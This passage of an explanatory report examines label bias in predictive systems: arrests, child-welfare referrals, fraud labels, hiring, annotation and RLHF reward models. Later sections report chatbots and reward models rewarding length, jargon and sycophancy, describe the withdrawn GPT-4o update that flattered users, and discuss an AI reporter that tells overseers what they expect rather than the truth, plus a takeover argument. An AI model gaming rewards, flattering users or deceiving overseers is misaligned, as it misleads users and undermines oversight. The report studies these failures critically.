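1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With ten offences, this comes to 95% at the Memphis rate and more than 99.9% at the Nashville rate, so the label would be almost equally good in both cities for very frequent offenders. In practice, the label is probably worse. Fogliato and colleagues cite research on a small group of people who commit more than 100 crimes a year and have a low chance of arrest for each one.

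The chance of arrest also varies by type of crime. Only about a quarter of the reported rapes led to an arrest, so a general risk score may underestimate the danger from a sex offender compared with someone who commits aggravated assaults. Fogliato and colleagues suggest correcting for this or building tools that predict one type of crime, as some already do for violence between partners. The features have the same fault as the label, because a list of past arrests leaves out offences that never led to an arrest.

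### Police records compared with other evidence

Police reports omit crimes the police never heard about, so researchers estimate these using the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks a representative sample of US households about crimes they have suffered. In 2019, the survey suggested that victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police. About half of the reported incidents in the 16 states led to an arrest. The two figures cover different mixes of crimes, but together they suggest that very roughly one violent crime in five leads to an arrest.

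The survey also provides the best argument for using arrests for violent crime. For the four types of violent crime that both sources cover, the racial make-up of the offenders victims describe roughly matches that of the people police arrest. This is compatible with the lower arrest rates for Black offenders in the table, because higher reporting rates could offset them. Most violent crimes involve a victim and an offender of the same race, and Fogliato and colleagues note that crimes against Black victims are generally more likely to reach the police. If victims reported 50% of the crimes by one group and police made arrests in 40% of those cases, while the figures for another group were 40% and 50%, then 20% of the crimes by each group would lead to an arrest.

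Matching national averages are reassuring about the overall racial balance of violent arrests, but they don't make re-arrest a good label for individuals. Two people who behave the same way, one in Memphis and one in Nashville, can still have very different chances of arrest.

For drug offences, the evidence points the other way. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* cites a study of drug dealing in Seattle, which used surveys and direct observation to estimate the racial make-up of the people delivering drugs. Black people who delivered drugs were more likely to face arrest than White people who did so, because the police concentrated their resources in certain areas. Another study that the paper cites used the movement of mobile phones to estimate how much speeding took place in different neighbourhoods. Even after adjusting for this, the researchers found that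 some neighbourhoods received more speeding tickets than others. (The paper also proves that adding neighbourhood to a model of re-arrest can make it worse at predicting crime.)

The speeding study comes closest to measuring Y* directly, because a phone's movements do not depend on where the police are. Researchers have nothing comparable for most crimes. The direction of a risk tool's bias depends partly on which arrests its developers count. Black offenders may be more likely to be arrested for drug offences but less likely to be arrested for assaults and robberies. A label that included every arrest would combine these opposite errors, which could partly cancel in each group's average but would still affect different people.

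### Danger to a child

Staff who take calls about possible child abuse decide which families to investigate. They want to know whether a child is in danger, but nobody records that directly. Developers of screening tools have instead used records of another referral of the same family and of the child's placement in foster care.

A label like this can produce both false positives and false negatives. A referral requires someone, such as a teacher or a neighbour, to suspect abuse and report it, and that person may be mistaken. In the following invented example, a child is in danger in 100 of the 1,000 families in each group.

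| | Families in contact with many public services | Families in contact with few |
|---|---|---|
| Child in danger, referred again | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Child not in danger, referred again | 180 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| All families referred again | 25% | 8.5% |

The two groups are equally dangerous, but a model that could tell them apart would learn to assign the first almost three times the risk. Most of the difference comes from mistaken referrals rather than better detection of real danger. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* describes this concern about real screening tools, which critics suspect of simply flagging the families who have the most contact with social services. The invented figures show how this could happen, but not how large the effect is in practice.

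An agency presumably needs stronger grounds to place a child in foster care than to record a phone call, which should reduce false positives. But the agency's staff help decide who is placed, so the model partly predicts what they will do. If they are quicker to remove children from some families than from others where the danger is equal, the model will learn that pattern. A high score could then lead to an investigation, and the investigation to a placement that makes the score look correct. A child whose abuse nobody discovers counts as safe under both labels.

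### Mistakes counted as fraud

A benefit claim is fraudulent only if the claimant meant to deceive, and intent is hard to establish. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity* reports that, for an algorithm meant to find fraud, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions instead labelled claims by whether they contained an inaccuracy, which is easier to determine. A person who hid a job and a person who misunderstood a form would get the same label.

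Suppose that 2% of claimants commit fraud, whatever their circumstances. Among the honest claimants, 3% of those with simple circumstances make a mistake, compared with 12% of those whose income or health keeps changing. The model would learn that the risk of an inaccurate claim is about 5% for the first group and 14% for the second. About 40% of the inaccurate claims from the first group would be fraudulent, but only about 15% of those from the second. People with complicated lives would face many more investigations even though they are no more likely to commit fraud.

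Independent investigations later found that the department's algorithm made systematically more errors for some groups than for others, with differences by disability, age and other characteristics. Honest mistakes on more complicated claims could produce this pattern, but other faults could too, so the finding doesn't show that the label caused it.

Inaccuracy would be a reasonable target if the department only wanted to correct its payments, since an overpayment costs the same whether or not the claimant intended it. It becomes a problem when officials treat the score as grounds for suspecting someone of fraud. Officials also find inaccuracies only in claims they check, so unchecked claims have no reliable label.

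### When the decision determines whose outcome is known

An undetected offence appears in the records as an incorrect "no" that looks the same as a correct one. This differs from selective labels, where the outcome is missing. For example, a court has no re-arrest outcome for a defendant it detained.

Suppose that 1,000 defendants come before a judge, who releases 700 of them. Police re-arrest 140 of the 700, or 20%. If the judge had released everyone, the overall rate would have been

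0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × u

where u is the share of the other 300 whom the police would have re-arrested. The records contain no information about u. If it is 0%, the overall rate is 14%, and if it is 100%, the overall rate is 44%. The range is 30 percentage points wide because the judge detained 30% of the defendants. A larger file would not narrow it, since a million cases with the same proportions would give the same range.

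Assuming that judges recognise risk at least as well as chance narrows the range. In that case u is at least 20%, and the overall rate lies between 20% and 44%. The assumption is plausible, but the quality of judges' decisions is often what researchers want to find out.

Many developers train on the 700 and apply the model to everyone. As with the pneumonia patients, this fails if the decisions depended on something that nobody recorded. For example, a judge might release young men with long criminal records only if a relative comes to court and offers to supervise them. In the data, young men with long criminal records would then do fairly well after release, and a model might recommend releasing those who have nobody to supervise them.

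### Learning from lenient judges

Some courts assign cases to judges at random, so each judge gets a similar mix of defendants, even in characteristics that nobody records. Some judges release more defendants than others. Suppose the judge in the example is judge B, and two colleagues each hear 1,000 cases from the same pool.

| Judge | Released | Re-arrested | Lowest possible rate if all released | Highest possible rate if all released |
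|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 80 | 8% | 58% |
| B | 700 | 140 | 14% | 44% |
| C | 900 | 210 | 21% | 31% |

The three groups of defendants differ only by chance, so the same overall rate must fit all three rows. This narrows the range to 21–31%, the range calculated from the most lenient judge's records. If judge B had released all 1,000 defendants, police would therefore have re-arrested between 210 and 310 of them. The 700 defendants B did release accounted for 140 of those re-arrests, so the 300 B detained would have accounted for between 70 and 170, a rate of 23% to 57%. The rate among those B released was 20%, so B detained the riskier group.

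If researchers also assume that the judges rank defendants in the same order and differ only in how many they release, then Judge C releases everyone B would, plus another 200 people. Police re-arrest 70 more of C's defendants than of B's, so the re-arrest rate among those 200 is 35%. That rate is useful for deciding whether B should release a few more people. But judges may disagree about who is dangerous, and in that case the 35% mixes people whom only C would release with people whom only B would. The range of 21–31% doesn't depend on the judges ranking defendants in the same order.

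It assumes that judges affect re-arrest only through the decision to release. If C also orders close supervision for the people C releases, their re-arrest rate will be a poor guide to the rate without supervision. The range is also for the average across all defendants, and it may remain very wide for the most difficult cases. If even C releases only 10 of 100 defendants accused of a serious violent crime, and police re-arrest 2 of them, the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 2% to 92%.

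Data from a lenient judge's cases still leave out undetected crimes. The 21–31% range is for re-arrest, so the share of defendants who would commit another crime could be considerably higher.

### Heart attacks in patients whom doctors did not test

Doctors create a similar gap in the records when they decide which emergency patients to test for a heart attack. Obermeyer (2023) describes training a model to predict whether a catheter test will find a blocked coronary artery, which he considers a good but imperfect proxy for a heart attack. Using the test result as the label avoids relying on a doctor's opinion, but 98–99% of patients never have the test.

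With so few tests, the method used for the judges would reveal almost nothing on its own. If doctors tested 20 of 1,000 patients and found 3 blockages, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 98.3%. If doctors on another shift tested twice as many patients, the range would still be about 96 points wide. Researchers therefore also have to check untested patients' later outcomes for signs of a missed heart attack.

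Variation between doctors is still useful for checking such evidence. Doctors on some shifts test more than those on others, and patients do not usually choose when to have an emergency, so researchers can compare similar patients who arrived during different shifts. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used this comparison to confirm their finding that doctors test some patients too much and others too little. They also found suggestive evidence that doctors give too much weight to striking symptoms such as chest pain. If so, a model trained only on tested patients would have the least evidence about heart attacks without chest pain, which doctors are most likely to miss.

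## Human judgements as the thing predicted

A doctor's decision to order a test affects whose blocked artery is recorded, but the test result does not depend on the doctor's opinion. In many other data sets, the label is itself an opinion. Nobody can directly measure an applicant's promise or the quality of a written answer, so builders train models on what people decided or said about them. The model then learns to predict those judgements, including the effects of anything besides Y* that influenced them.

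### Admissions and hiring decisions

St George's Hospital Medical School in London had about 2,000 applicants a year for 150 places. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, a staff member named Franglen wrote a program in the 1970s to choose whom to interview, and the school expected it to make admissions fairer. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, describes how Franglen studied the admissions staff's choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, it had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982, the program was doing all the initial selection.

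The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and racial minorities were less likely to get an interview, regardless of their academic records. Two senior lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in 1986. The editorial says that as many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The school accepted the commission's findings and changed its procedures, according to Hansard (1988), the record of UK parliamentary proceedings.

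Franglen fitted the program by hand, but a trained model would have had the same target, Y, which was the panel's grading. Y* was something like an applicant's promise as a doctor. A program that ignored sex and race would probably have scored worse on agreement with the panel. The 60 applicants were only 3% of the total, so the correlation could be high despite the discrimination. But the school interviewed about a quarter of its applicants, so 60 people amounted to about 12% of the interview places.

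According to the editorial, the program introduced no new bias and only reflected the panel's. The high correlation supports this, though it does not show that the program weighted sex and race exactly as the panel had. St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, and the editorial asks what was happening at the other schools. Their panels may have had similar habits that nobody had written down as rules.

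Amazon began building a machine-learning hiring tool in 2014. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) drew on interviews with five people familiar with the project. The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, using résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the models neutral to the terms it had found, but they might still have discriminated in other ways.

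The shortage of women in the data may not be enough to explain this case, although people often cite it as the reason. Suppose 9,000 men and 1,000 women had applied, recruiters had hired 5% of each, and the label was whether the person was hired. The word "women's" would then not help predict the label, and a model with enough data would give it almost no weight. Dastin's account is consistent with either of two explanations that would produce a penalty: recruiters hired a smaller share of the women, or the models scored people by their resemblance to past applicants, who were mostly men.

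Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. Besides being biased, the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations.

Job performance would be closer to what an employer wants to know, but a company has this information only for the people it hired, and much of it is managers' opinions. The label is still a judgement even if reviewers score applicants against a written rubric.

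### Annotation as measurement

Hiring panels make decisions for their own purposes, and the labels are a by-product. AI developers also pay people to produce labels, for example by marking which comments are offensive. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat these labels as measurements with several sources of error, as survey researchers have long treated answers to questionnaires. In this report's notation, the label that rater i gives to item j on occasion t is

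Yᵢⱼₜ = Y*ⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + εᵢⱼₜ

Here β is the error that comes from the item, which may be ambiguous or difficult, and ρ is the rater's lasting tendency, such as being strict. The last term, ε, covers the circumstances of the moment, such as tiredness or distraction, together with chance. (For labels that are categories rather than numbers, the parts add up on an underlying scale such as log-odds.)

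Suppose an answer deserves 6 out of 10, but it sounds so confident that everyone overrates it by 1 point. Some raters are also 2 points too strict and others 2 points too lenient. If a developer averages the scores of enough raters, the differences in strictness and the day-to-day variation cancel out, but the average approaches 7. The extra point is label bias, which hiring more raters would not remove.

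Some tasks may have no single Y*. Two people can disagree about whether a sarcastic remark is offensive without either being wrong. Chew and colleagues allow for this by adding a term δᵢⱼ to Y*ⱼ, so that each rater has their own true answer. A rater can still get that answer wrong, for instance by missing the sarcasm.

The researchers tested the framework on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had decided whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained their choices. Two months later, the same four people judged all the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them.

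The results depended on what counted as an error. When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus, errors varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 in log-odds) than between annotators (0.30) or occasions (0.22). When they counted only labels that annotators later rejected themselves, the standard deviations were 0.05 for items and 1.19 for annotators. By this second measure, a typical annotator would reject about 7% of their own labels, while annotators one standard deviation below or above that would reject about 2% or 21%.

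The odds that an annotator's answer departed from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous sentences, but annotators were less likely to reject their own answers to them. The figure of nine is partly circular, because the researchers identified ambiguity from the annotations. Some pairs of annotators also accepted each other's reasoning more often than other pairs. Chew and colleagues take this as evidence of stable differences in interpretation, though they acknowledge that two people might agree because they use the same shortcut. With only four annotators, any estimate of how much people differ is rough.

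Labelling by majority vote would be reasonable if most disagreement came from carelessness. But if people have different but stable interpretations, the majority label gives the larger group's interpretation, and a model trained on it will be systematically wrong about what the others think.

### How comparisons train a reward model

Developers of AI chatbots also rely on raters, because they want accurate, useful answers but cannot write a formula for those qualities. They often show raters two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, then train a reward model to predict the choices.

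Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, set out the standard method. Each training example contains a prompt, the answer the rater chose and the one the rater rejected. The reward model reads the prompt with one answer at a time and gives each answer a single number, r. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

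P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

over all the examples. If 75% of raters choose A over B, this loss is smallest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.75, so A's lead should be the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. As with squared error, the model learns the average label. Here Y is a rater's choice, and Y*, the quality of the answer, again appears nowhere in the calculation.

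Developers then use the reward model to train the chatbot. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

A small bias in the choices can matter more at this stage than it did in the data. Suppose the log-odds of choosing A depend on the difference in quality, q, plus a small bonus for length:

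log-odds = q(A) − q(B) + 0.2 × (extra length of A, in hundreds of words)

If the two answers in a typical comparison differ by 50 words, the length bonus moves an even choice only from 50% to 52.5%, which someone inspecting the data could easily overlook. But the reward model has learned that r = q + 0.2 × length, with length in hundreds of words. If this pattern continues for longer answers, the chatbot can gain a full point by adding 500 words. This is usually easier than improving quality enough to win over 73% of raters, which would gain it the same amount.

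Each comparison also contains very little information. Oprea and Bâra note that a rater may weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity, but the training data includes only which answer won. They trained ten models on HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic, and none reached an AUC above 0.74. Adding four simple features, including the answer's length and whether it was a refusal, raised the best AUC to 0.84. These features helped predict which answers raters chose, but that doesn't necessarily make the model a better measure of quality.

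### What raters reward

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what people say they want from AI answers with the answers they rate highly. They used PRISM, a public data set in which 1,396 people first stated how important seven qualities, such as being factual or safe, were to them. The participants then held conversations in which up to four models answered the same opening prompt, and rated each answer from 1 to 100.

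Length had the strongest link with the ratings, although the survey had not asked about it. Among answers to the same prompt, one standard deviation more length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher. Relevance to the prompt was associated with 3.7 more points and lists or headings with 1.9 more, while refusals and disclaimers were associated with 2.1 fewer. People also perceived longer answers as more factual.

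Longer answers may have deserved some of their advantage, since the median answer had only 57 words and many longer ones presumably contained more useful information. The link with length was also weaker, at 1.8 points, when participants later compared two answers from the same model. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings.

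To find out whether reward models respond to length itself, researchers have to change the length of an answer while keeping its content the same. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate it. The model then rewrote that version to remove the exaggeration, so that both versions contained any side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the majority view counted as the human preference.

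The team tested four reward models trained on the same widely used collection of comparisons. Averaged over the five features, the models' preference differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness it differed in more than half, so tossing a coin would have matched people better. For lists it differed in only about 15%, because people liked the lists too. (The paper calls this "miscalibration", although it measures disagreement rather than calibration as defined earlier.)

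The training data contained hints of these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models exaggerate small patterns in the data. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices but −0.12 with people's.

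Part of this exaggeration may come from the researchers counting only which answer scored higher, not by how much. A reward model that had learned the 54.4% figure exactly would give the answer with jargon a lead of only about 0.18, but it would still score that answer higher in every pair that was otherwise equal. The concern remains, because training a chatbot to raise its score rewards jargon whether the lead is 0.18 or 1.8.

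The result was different for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. The reward models favoured sycophantic answers about as often as people did, though not always in the same pairs. Three general-purpose AI models acting as judges chose the sycophantic answer more often, about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Developers increasingly use such judges in place of human raters, which does not necessarily remove the bias.

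The researchers also retrained the reward models on extra examples in which the answer with the exaggerated feature always lost. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but disagreement rose slightly for lists and sycophancy, which the models had not favoured more than people did.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company had about 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

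OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer a lead of 1 over a flattering one, while users' thumbs give the flattering answer a lead of 1.5. If the thumbs have a share w of the total weight, the candid answer's lead is

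(1 − w) × 1 − w × 1.5 = 1 − 2.5w

The candid answer wins until w reaches 40%, and beyond that point training favours flattery. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

The tests before release mostly looked good, and the small number of users who had been given the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive response from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

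A trial that counts users' approval could not have settled the matter, because the model had learned, among other things, to produce approval. Such a trial has the same weakness as a held-out test on records from the same hospital. The testers' impressions were vaguer but closer to an independent measure of Y*. OpenAI now says it will block a release over concerns like these even when the user trials look good.

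This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake, and it does not isolate the effect of the thumbs data. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's first statement, which gave a more general explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A person may enjoy an answer and regret following it a month later, but a button pressed on the day records only the enjoyment.

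### Whether ratings are preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often have no view to report, unlike those discussed so far. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and may give a different answer a few months later. Psychologists have found that people also form preferences on the spot, influenced by the wording and order of the options. Other raters each apply a word like "helpful" consistently but differ in what they mean by it.

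The researchers compared ratings that the same person gave to the same or very similar material. In PRISM, 20% of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, a data set of harm ratings, 36% did. One person gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions to the same exchange, in which the user wrote "Hello" and the AI offered to help.

Among the inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 44 involved exactly the same prompt and answer. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of these (57%) the person had no real preference. They had selected this small set for inconsistency, so the percentage is not an estimate of how many ratings overall reflect no real preference. They also accept that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer reflect stable preferences.

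If raters without a view chose at random, the damage would be limited. Suppose 70% of raters have a view and 80% of those prefer answer A, while the other 30% choose at random. A then gets 71% of the recorded choices. The reward model learns a smaller lead for A than it would from the raters with a view alone, but it still scores A higher. The damage is greater when raters without a view rely on the same cue, such as length. If two answers are equally good, raters with a view split evenly, and the other 30% choose the longer answer 70% of the time, the longer answer gets 56% of the recorded choices. The reward model then learns to score longer answers higher.

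Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency they found is systematic. In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators rated harm 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. But someone who rates nearly everything at 100 is bound to be consistent, so the link may come partly from how people use the scale. The researchers leave open whether removing these annotators would improve reward models.

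In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined the narrower claim that chatbots flatter users because raters prefer agreement. They used an AI grader to judge how strongly each answer in three sets of comparisons agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The grader matched human verdicts about 92% of the time.

In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the answer they would find more helpful if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena contains votes by members of the public on a website that compares models. In Community Alignment, which was designed to capture diverse values, annotators in five countries chose among four answers. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, minus how often it agreed less.

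| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

On average, raters only slightly preferred answers that agreed with the user, and often did so when the user was right. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters in Chatbot Arena strongly favoured the more agreeable answer, while annotators for Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that pressure to agree comes from particular mixtures of claims, users and instructions.

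This weakens the idea that people simply like flattery, and it fits the argument that a rating depends partly on how the question is asked. It does not show which difference between the data sets matters, because they differ in their raters, prompts and the models that wrote the answers, as well as in their instructions. The researchers also did not train models on these comparisons. They point out that a reward model could learn a general link between agreement and reward from data in which most of the agreement was deserved. The length example shows that a small average lead can be enough for a model to learn such a link.

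In a separate experiment, they found that written instructions to an AI judge could create the same pressure. They asked a model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness, and the criteria for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. A small chatbot trained on criteria that emphasised one of 20 such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test answers on average, compared with 36.9% when the criteria emphasised the opposite. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

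### Predicting the human answer or reporting the truth

In most of these examples, a careful person with enough time could tell a good answer from one that merely pleases. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, examines what happens when people cannot tell the difference.

Its main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible action, and people choose actions whose predicted video looks good. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI might have inferred that the diamond would be gone, because it needs to model the theft to predict the video, but people could not tell this from the video alone.

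The builders therefore want to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there. They add a "reporter", a part that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions, and train it on cases where people are confident of the answer. This training could produce a "direct translator", which answers from the AI's internal information about the diamond, or a "human simulator", which predicts what a person watching the video would say and gives that as its answer.

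Let h be the answer a person would give, which serves as the label Y. When people judge correctly, h = Y*, so both reporters give the same answer and earn the same score. They differ only where people are wrong, so the simulator scores higher if the training data include any such cases. Suppose people mislabel 20 of 1,000 examples. The simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator only 980, so training would favour the simulator. The same problem arose in the earlier example of two equally ill groups, where the model with the true risks scored worse than the one that had learned the records.

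The builders can tell the two reporters apart only in cases where people would be mistaken and the builders know the truth by other means. For instance, they could stage thefts and use a hidden sensor to check whether the diamond was gone. Such cases sometimes arise naturally in medicine, as when doctors miss a stroke that is discovered later.

But a reporter could pass these tests by simulating a person who also knows what the hidden sensor shows. It would then fail only on tricks that fool the sensor as well. Each improvement to the checks leaves fewer cases where the two reporters differ, and those are the hardest for people to check. This may be good enough for everyday products, but it is less reassuring for an AI that can do things nobody understands.

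One reply is that training should favour the translator because its task is easier. If the AI has already worked out where the diamond is, reporting that should take less effort than simulating a human observer. The report considers encouraging this by penalising complicated or slow reporters. But it notes that translation may be complicated if the AI represents the world very differently from us, and that simulation may be easier if the AI already contains a model of people that the reporter could use. These counterexamples are hypothetical, and the report looks for a method that would work even in the worst case, so its failure to find one does not show that ordinary training usually produces a simulator.

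Another reply is that real systems fit neither description. The reward models in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues were poor simulators of people, since they favoured vague answers that most people rejected. A model can learn a rough rule that matches human choices in the training data but departs from both those choices and the truth elsewhere. The choice between two reporters is therefore too simple a description of current models, but this is hardly a reason for confidence, because a rough rule can also be wrong in cases nobody has checked.

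For some tasks, developers can replace human opinion with a program that checks mathematical proofs or runs code against tests. The label is then closer to Y*, though code can pass its tests without doing what the user wanted.

Christiano, who helped pioneer training from human feedback, has long argued that training AI systems for high scores could eventually lead to an AI takeover. He worries that such training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that capable models could learn to exploit flaws in the grading. The GPT-4o update is a mild example of the gap between approval and help. A chatbot can earn approval by flattery without any plan to deceive. The takeover argument needs much stronger assumptions, namely that models would pursue their own ends outside training and could overcome people's attempts to stop them.

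## Examining the target before training

A team can find many of these faults before training a model by talking to the people who keep the records and carefully reading a few hundred cases. Starting with the checks that take the least effort makes sense, because they sometimes show that the project needs a different label or should stop.

### Writing down the decision and the records

The first step is to write down the decision that the prediction will inform, the outcome of interest (Y*), the label the model will be trained on (Y), and who creates each record and why. Suppose a university has tutors for a few hundred of its 10,000 students and wants to offer them to the students most likely to drop out. The decision is who gets a tutor. Y* is whether a student would leave higher education without a degree if nobody stepped in. The university has no record of that, so the team chooses a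 label Y that is 1 if the student has no enrolment record the following autumn. The registrar's office creates those records to charge fees and report student numbers.

A student may be missing from the enrolment records because they transferred to another university, took a year off to recover from an illness, or gave up. The reason makes little difference to this year's fees, so the registrar may have no need to distinguish these cases. The records also count someone as enrolled if they have stopped attending but stay registered to keep a student visa.

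The features also need examining before training. An engineer who had asked the hospital staff about the pneumonia data might have learned that a recorded heart rate of 0 could mean the patient's heart rate was normal.

### The oracle test

Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, propose a thought experiment called the oracle test. A team imagines an oracle that perfectly predicts whether the recorded event will happen to each person, and asks which of its worries would remain. Better data or a better algorithm might resolve the worries that disappear, while those that remain concern the choice of target or how people will use the prediction.

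The researchers give four examples of concerns that can remain even when a prediction is perfect, and all four apply to the university. Suppose the oracle lists the 1,500 students who will not be enrolled next autumn.

- The target may be a poor proxy. Some of the 1,500 will transfer to universities they prefer, and the list omits students who stay registered but stop attending.
- The decision may depend on other things. A tutor might matter more to a student who will stay but fail half their courses than to one who will leave for a good job.
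- The list gives no reasons. A student who can't pay the rent and a student who can't follow the lectures need different help.
- The list does not show whom a tutor would help. Some students will leave whatever the university does.

The fourth concern also applies to students not on the list. Like the asthmatics with pneumonia, some of them may do well only because of the help they already get.

Chouldechova and colleagues developed the test while working on a tool for Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. The tool gives hotline staff a score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports of possible child abuse the county should investigate. It predicts whether the county will remove a child from home within two years if it investigates the report. The team chose this label partly because it considered removal a good proxy for severe maltreatment. It also chose it partly because hotline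 staff do not decide on removals, so they cannot directly make the prediction come true. The county also withholds the scores from the workers who investigate. These precautions reduce the risk of a feedback loop but do not eliminate it.

The first version also scored the chance that someone would report the child again if staff did not investigate. Of the children whose cases staff had turned away, 53% were reported again within two years. But when the county reviewed how this model had scored past cases, it concluded that the risk of another report was a poor guide to whether a case needed investigation, a problem that a more accurate model would not have fixed.

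The oracle test takes almost no effort, but its results depend on who takes part. A team of engineers might never think of the students who stay registered for a visa, while an adviser would probably mention them within minutes. The test also cannot show how large a problem is, such as whether transfers make up 5% or 50% of the 1,500.

### Seven questions about a measure

Social scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies social scientists' methods to predictive systems. It begins with reliability, which is whether a measure gives the same result when the thing it measures has not changed. For example, some US school districts judge teachers by changes in their students' test scores. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although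 a teacher's ability is very unlikely to change that much.

Even a simple sum can be unreliable. The UK's Universal Credit system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages paid in a month-long window that began when the person applied. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and receive too little benefit. The developers could have found this problem by moving the start of the window and checking whether the calculated income changed.

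A measure can be reliable and still capture the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven forms. The table gives a question for each form and applies it to non-enrolment as a measure of dropout.

| Form of validity | Question | Applied to non-enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the values look plausible? | Would advisers recognise most of the listed students as dropouts? |
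| Content | Does the measure cover all of the intended quantity and nothing else? | What about transfers, and students who have stopped attending? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same quantity? | Does it match records that follow students between universities? |
| Discriminant | Does it vary in ways that suggest it captures something else? | Does it mainly reflect who can afford to transfer? |
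| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that were not used to build it? | Are the listed students less likely to have a degree ten years later? |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers already believe about the quantity? | Is it more common among students who failed their first-year courses? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | Would departments discourage transfers to improve their figures? |

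Face validity is the weakest of these. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) compares it to a statistical test that can only reject, since it rules out measures that look implausible but doesn't show that the remaining ones are valid. Non-enrolment would pass easily as a measure of dropout, because most dropouts disappear from the enrolment records.

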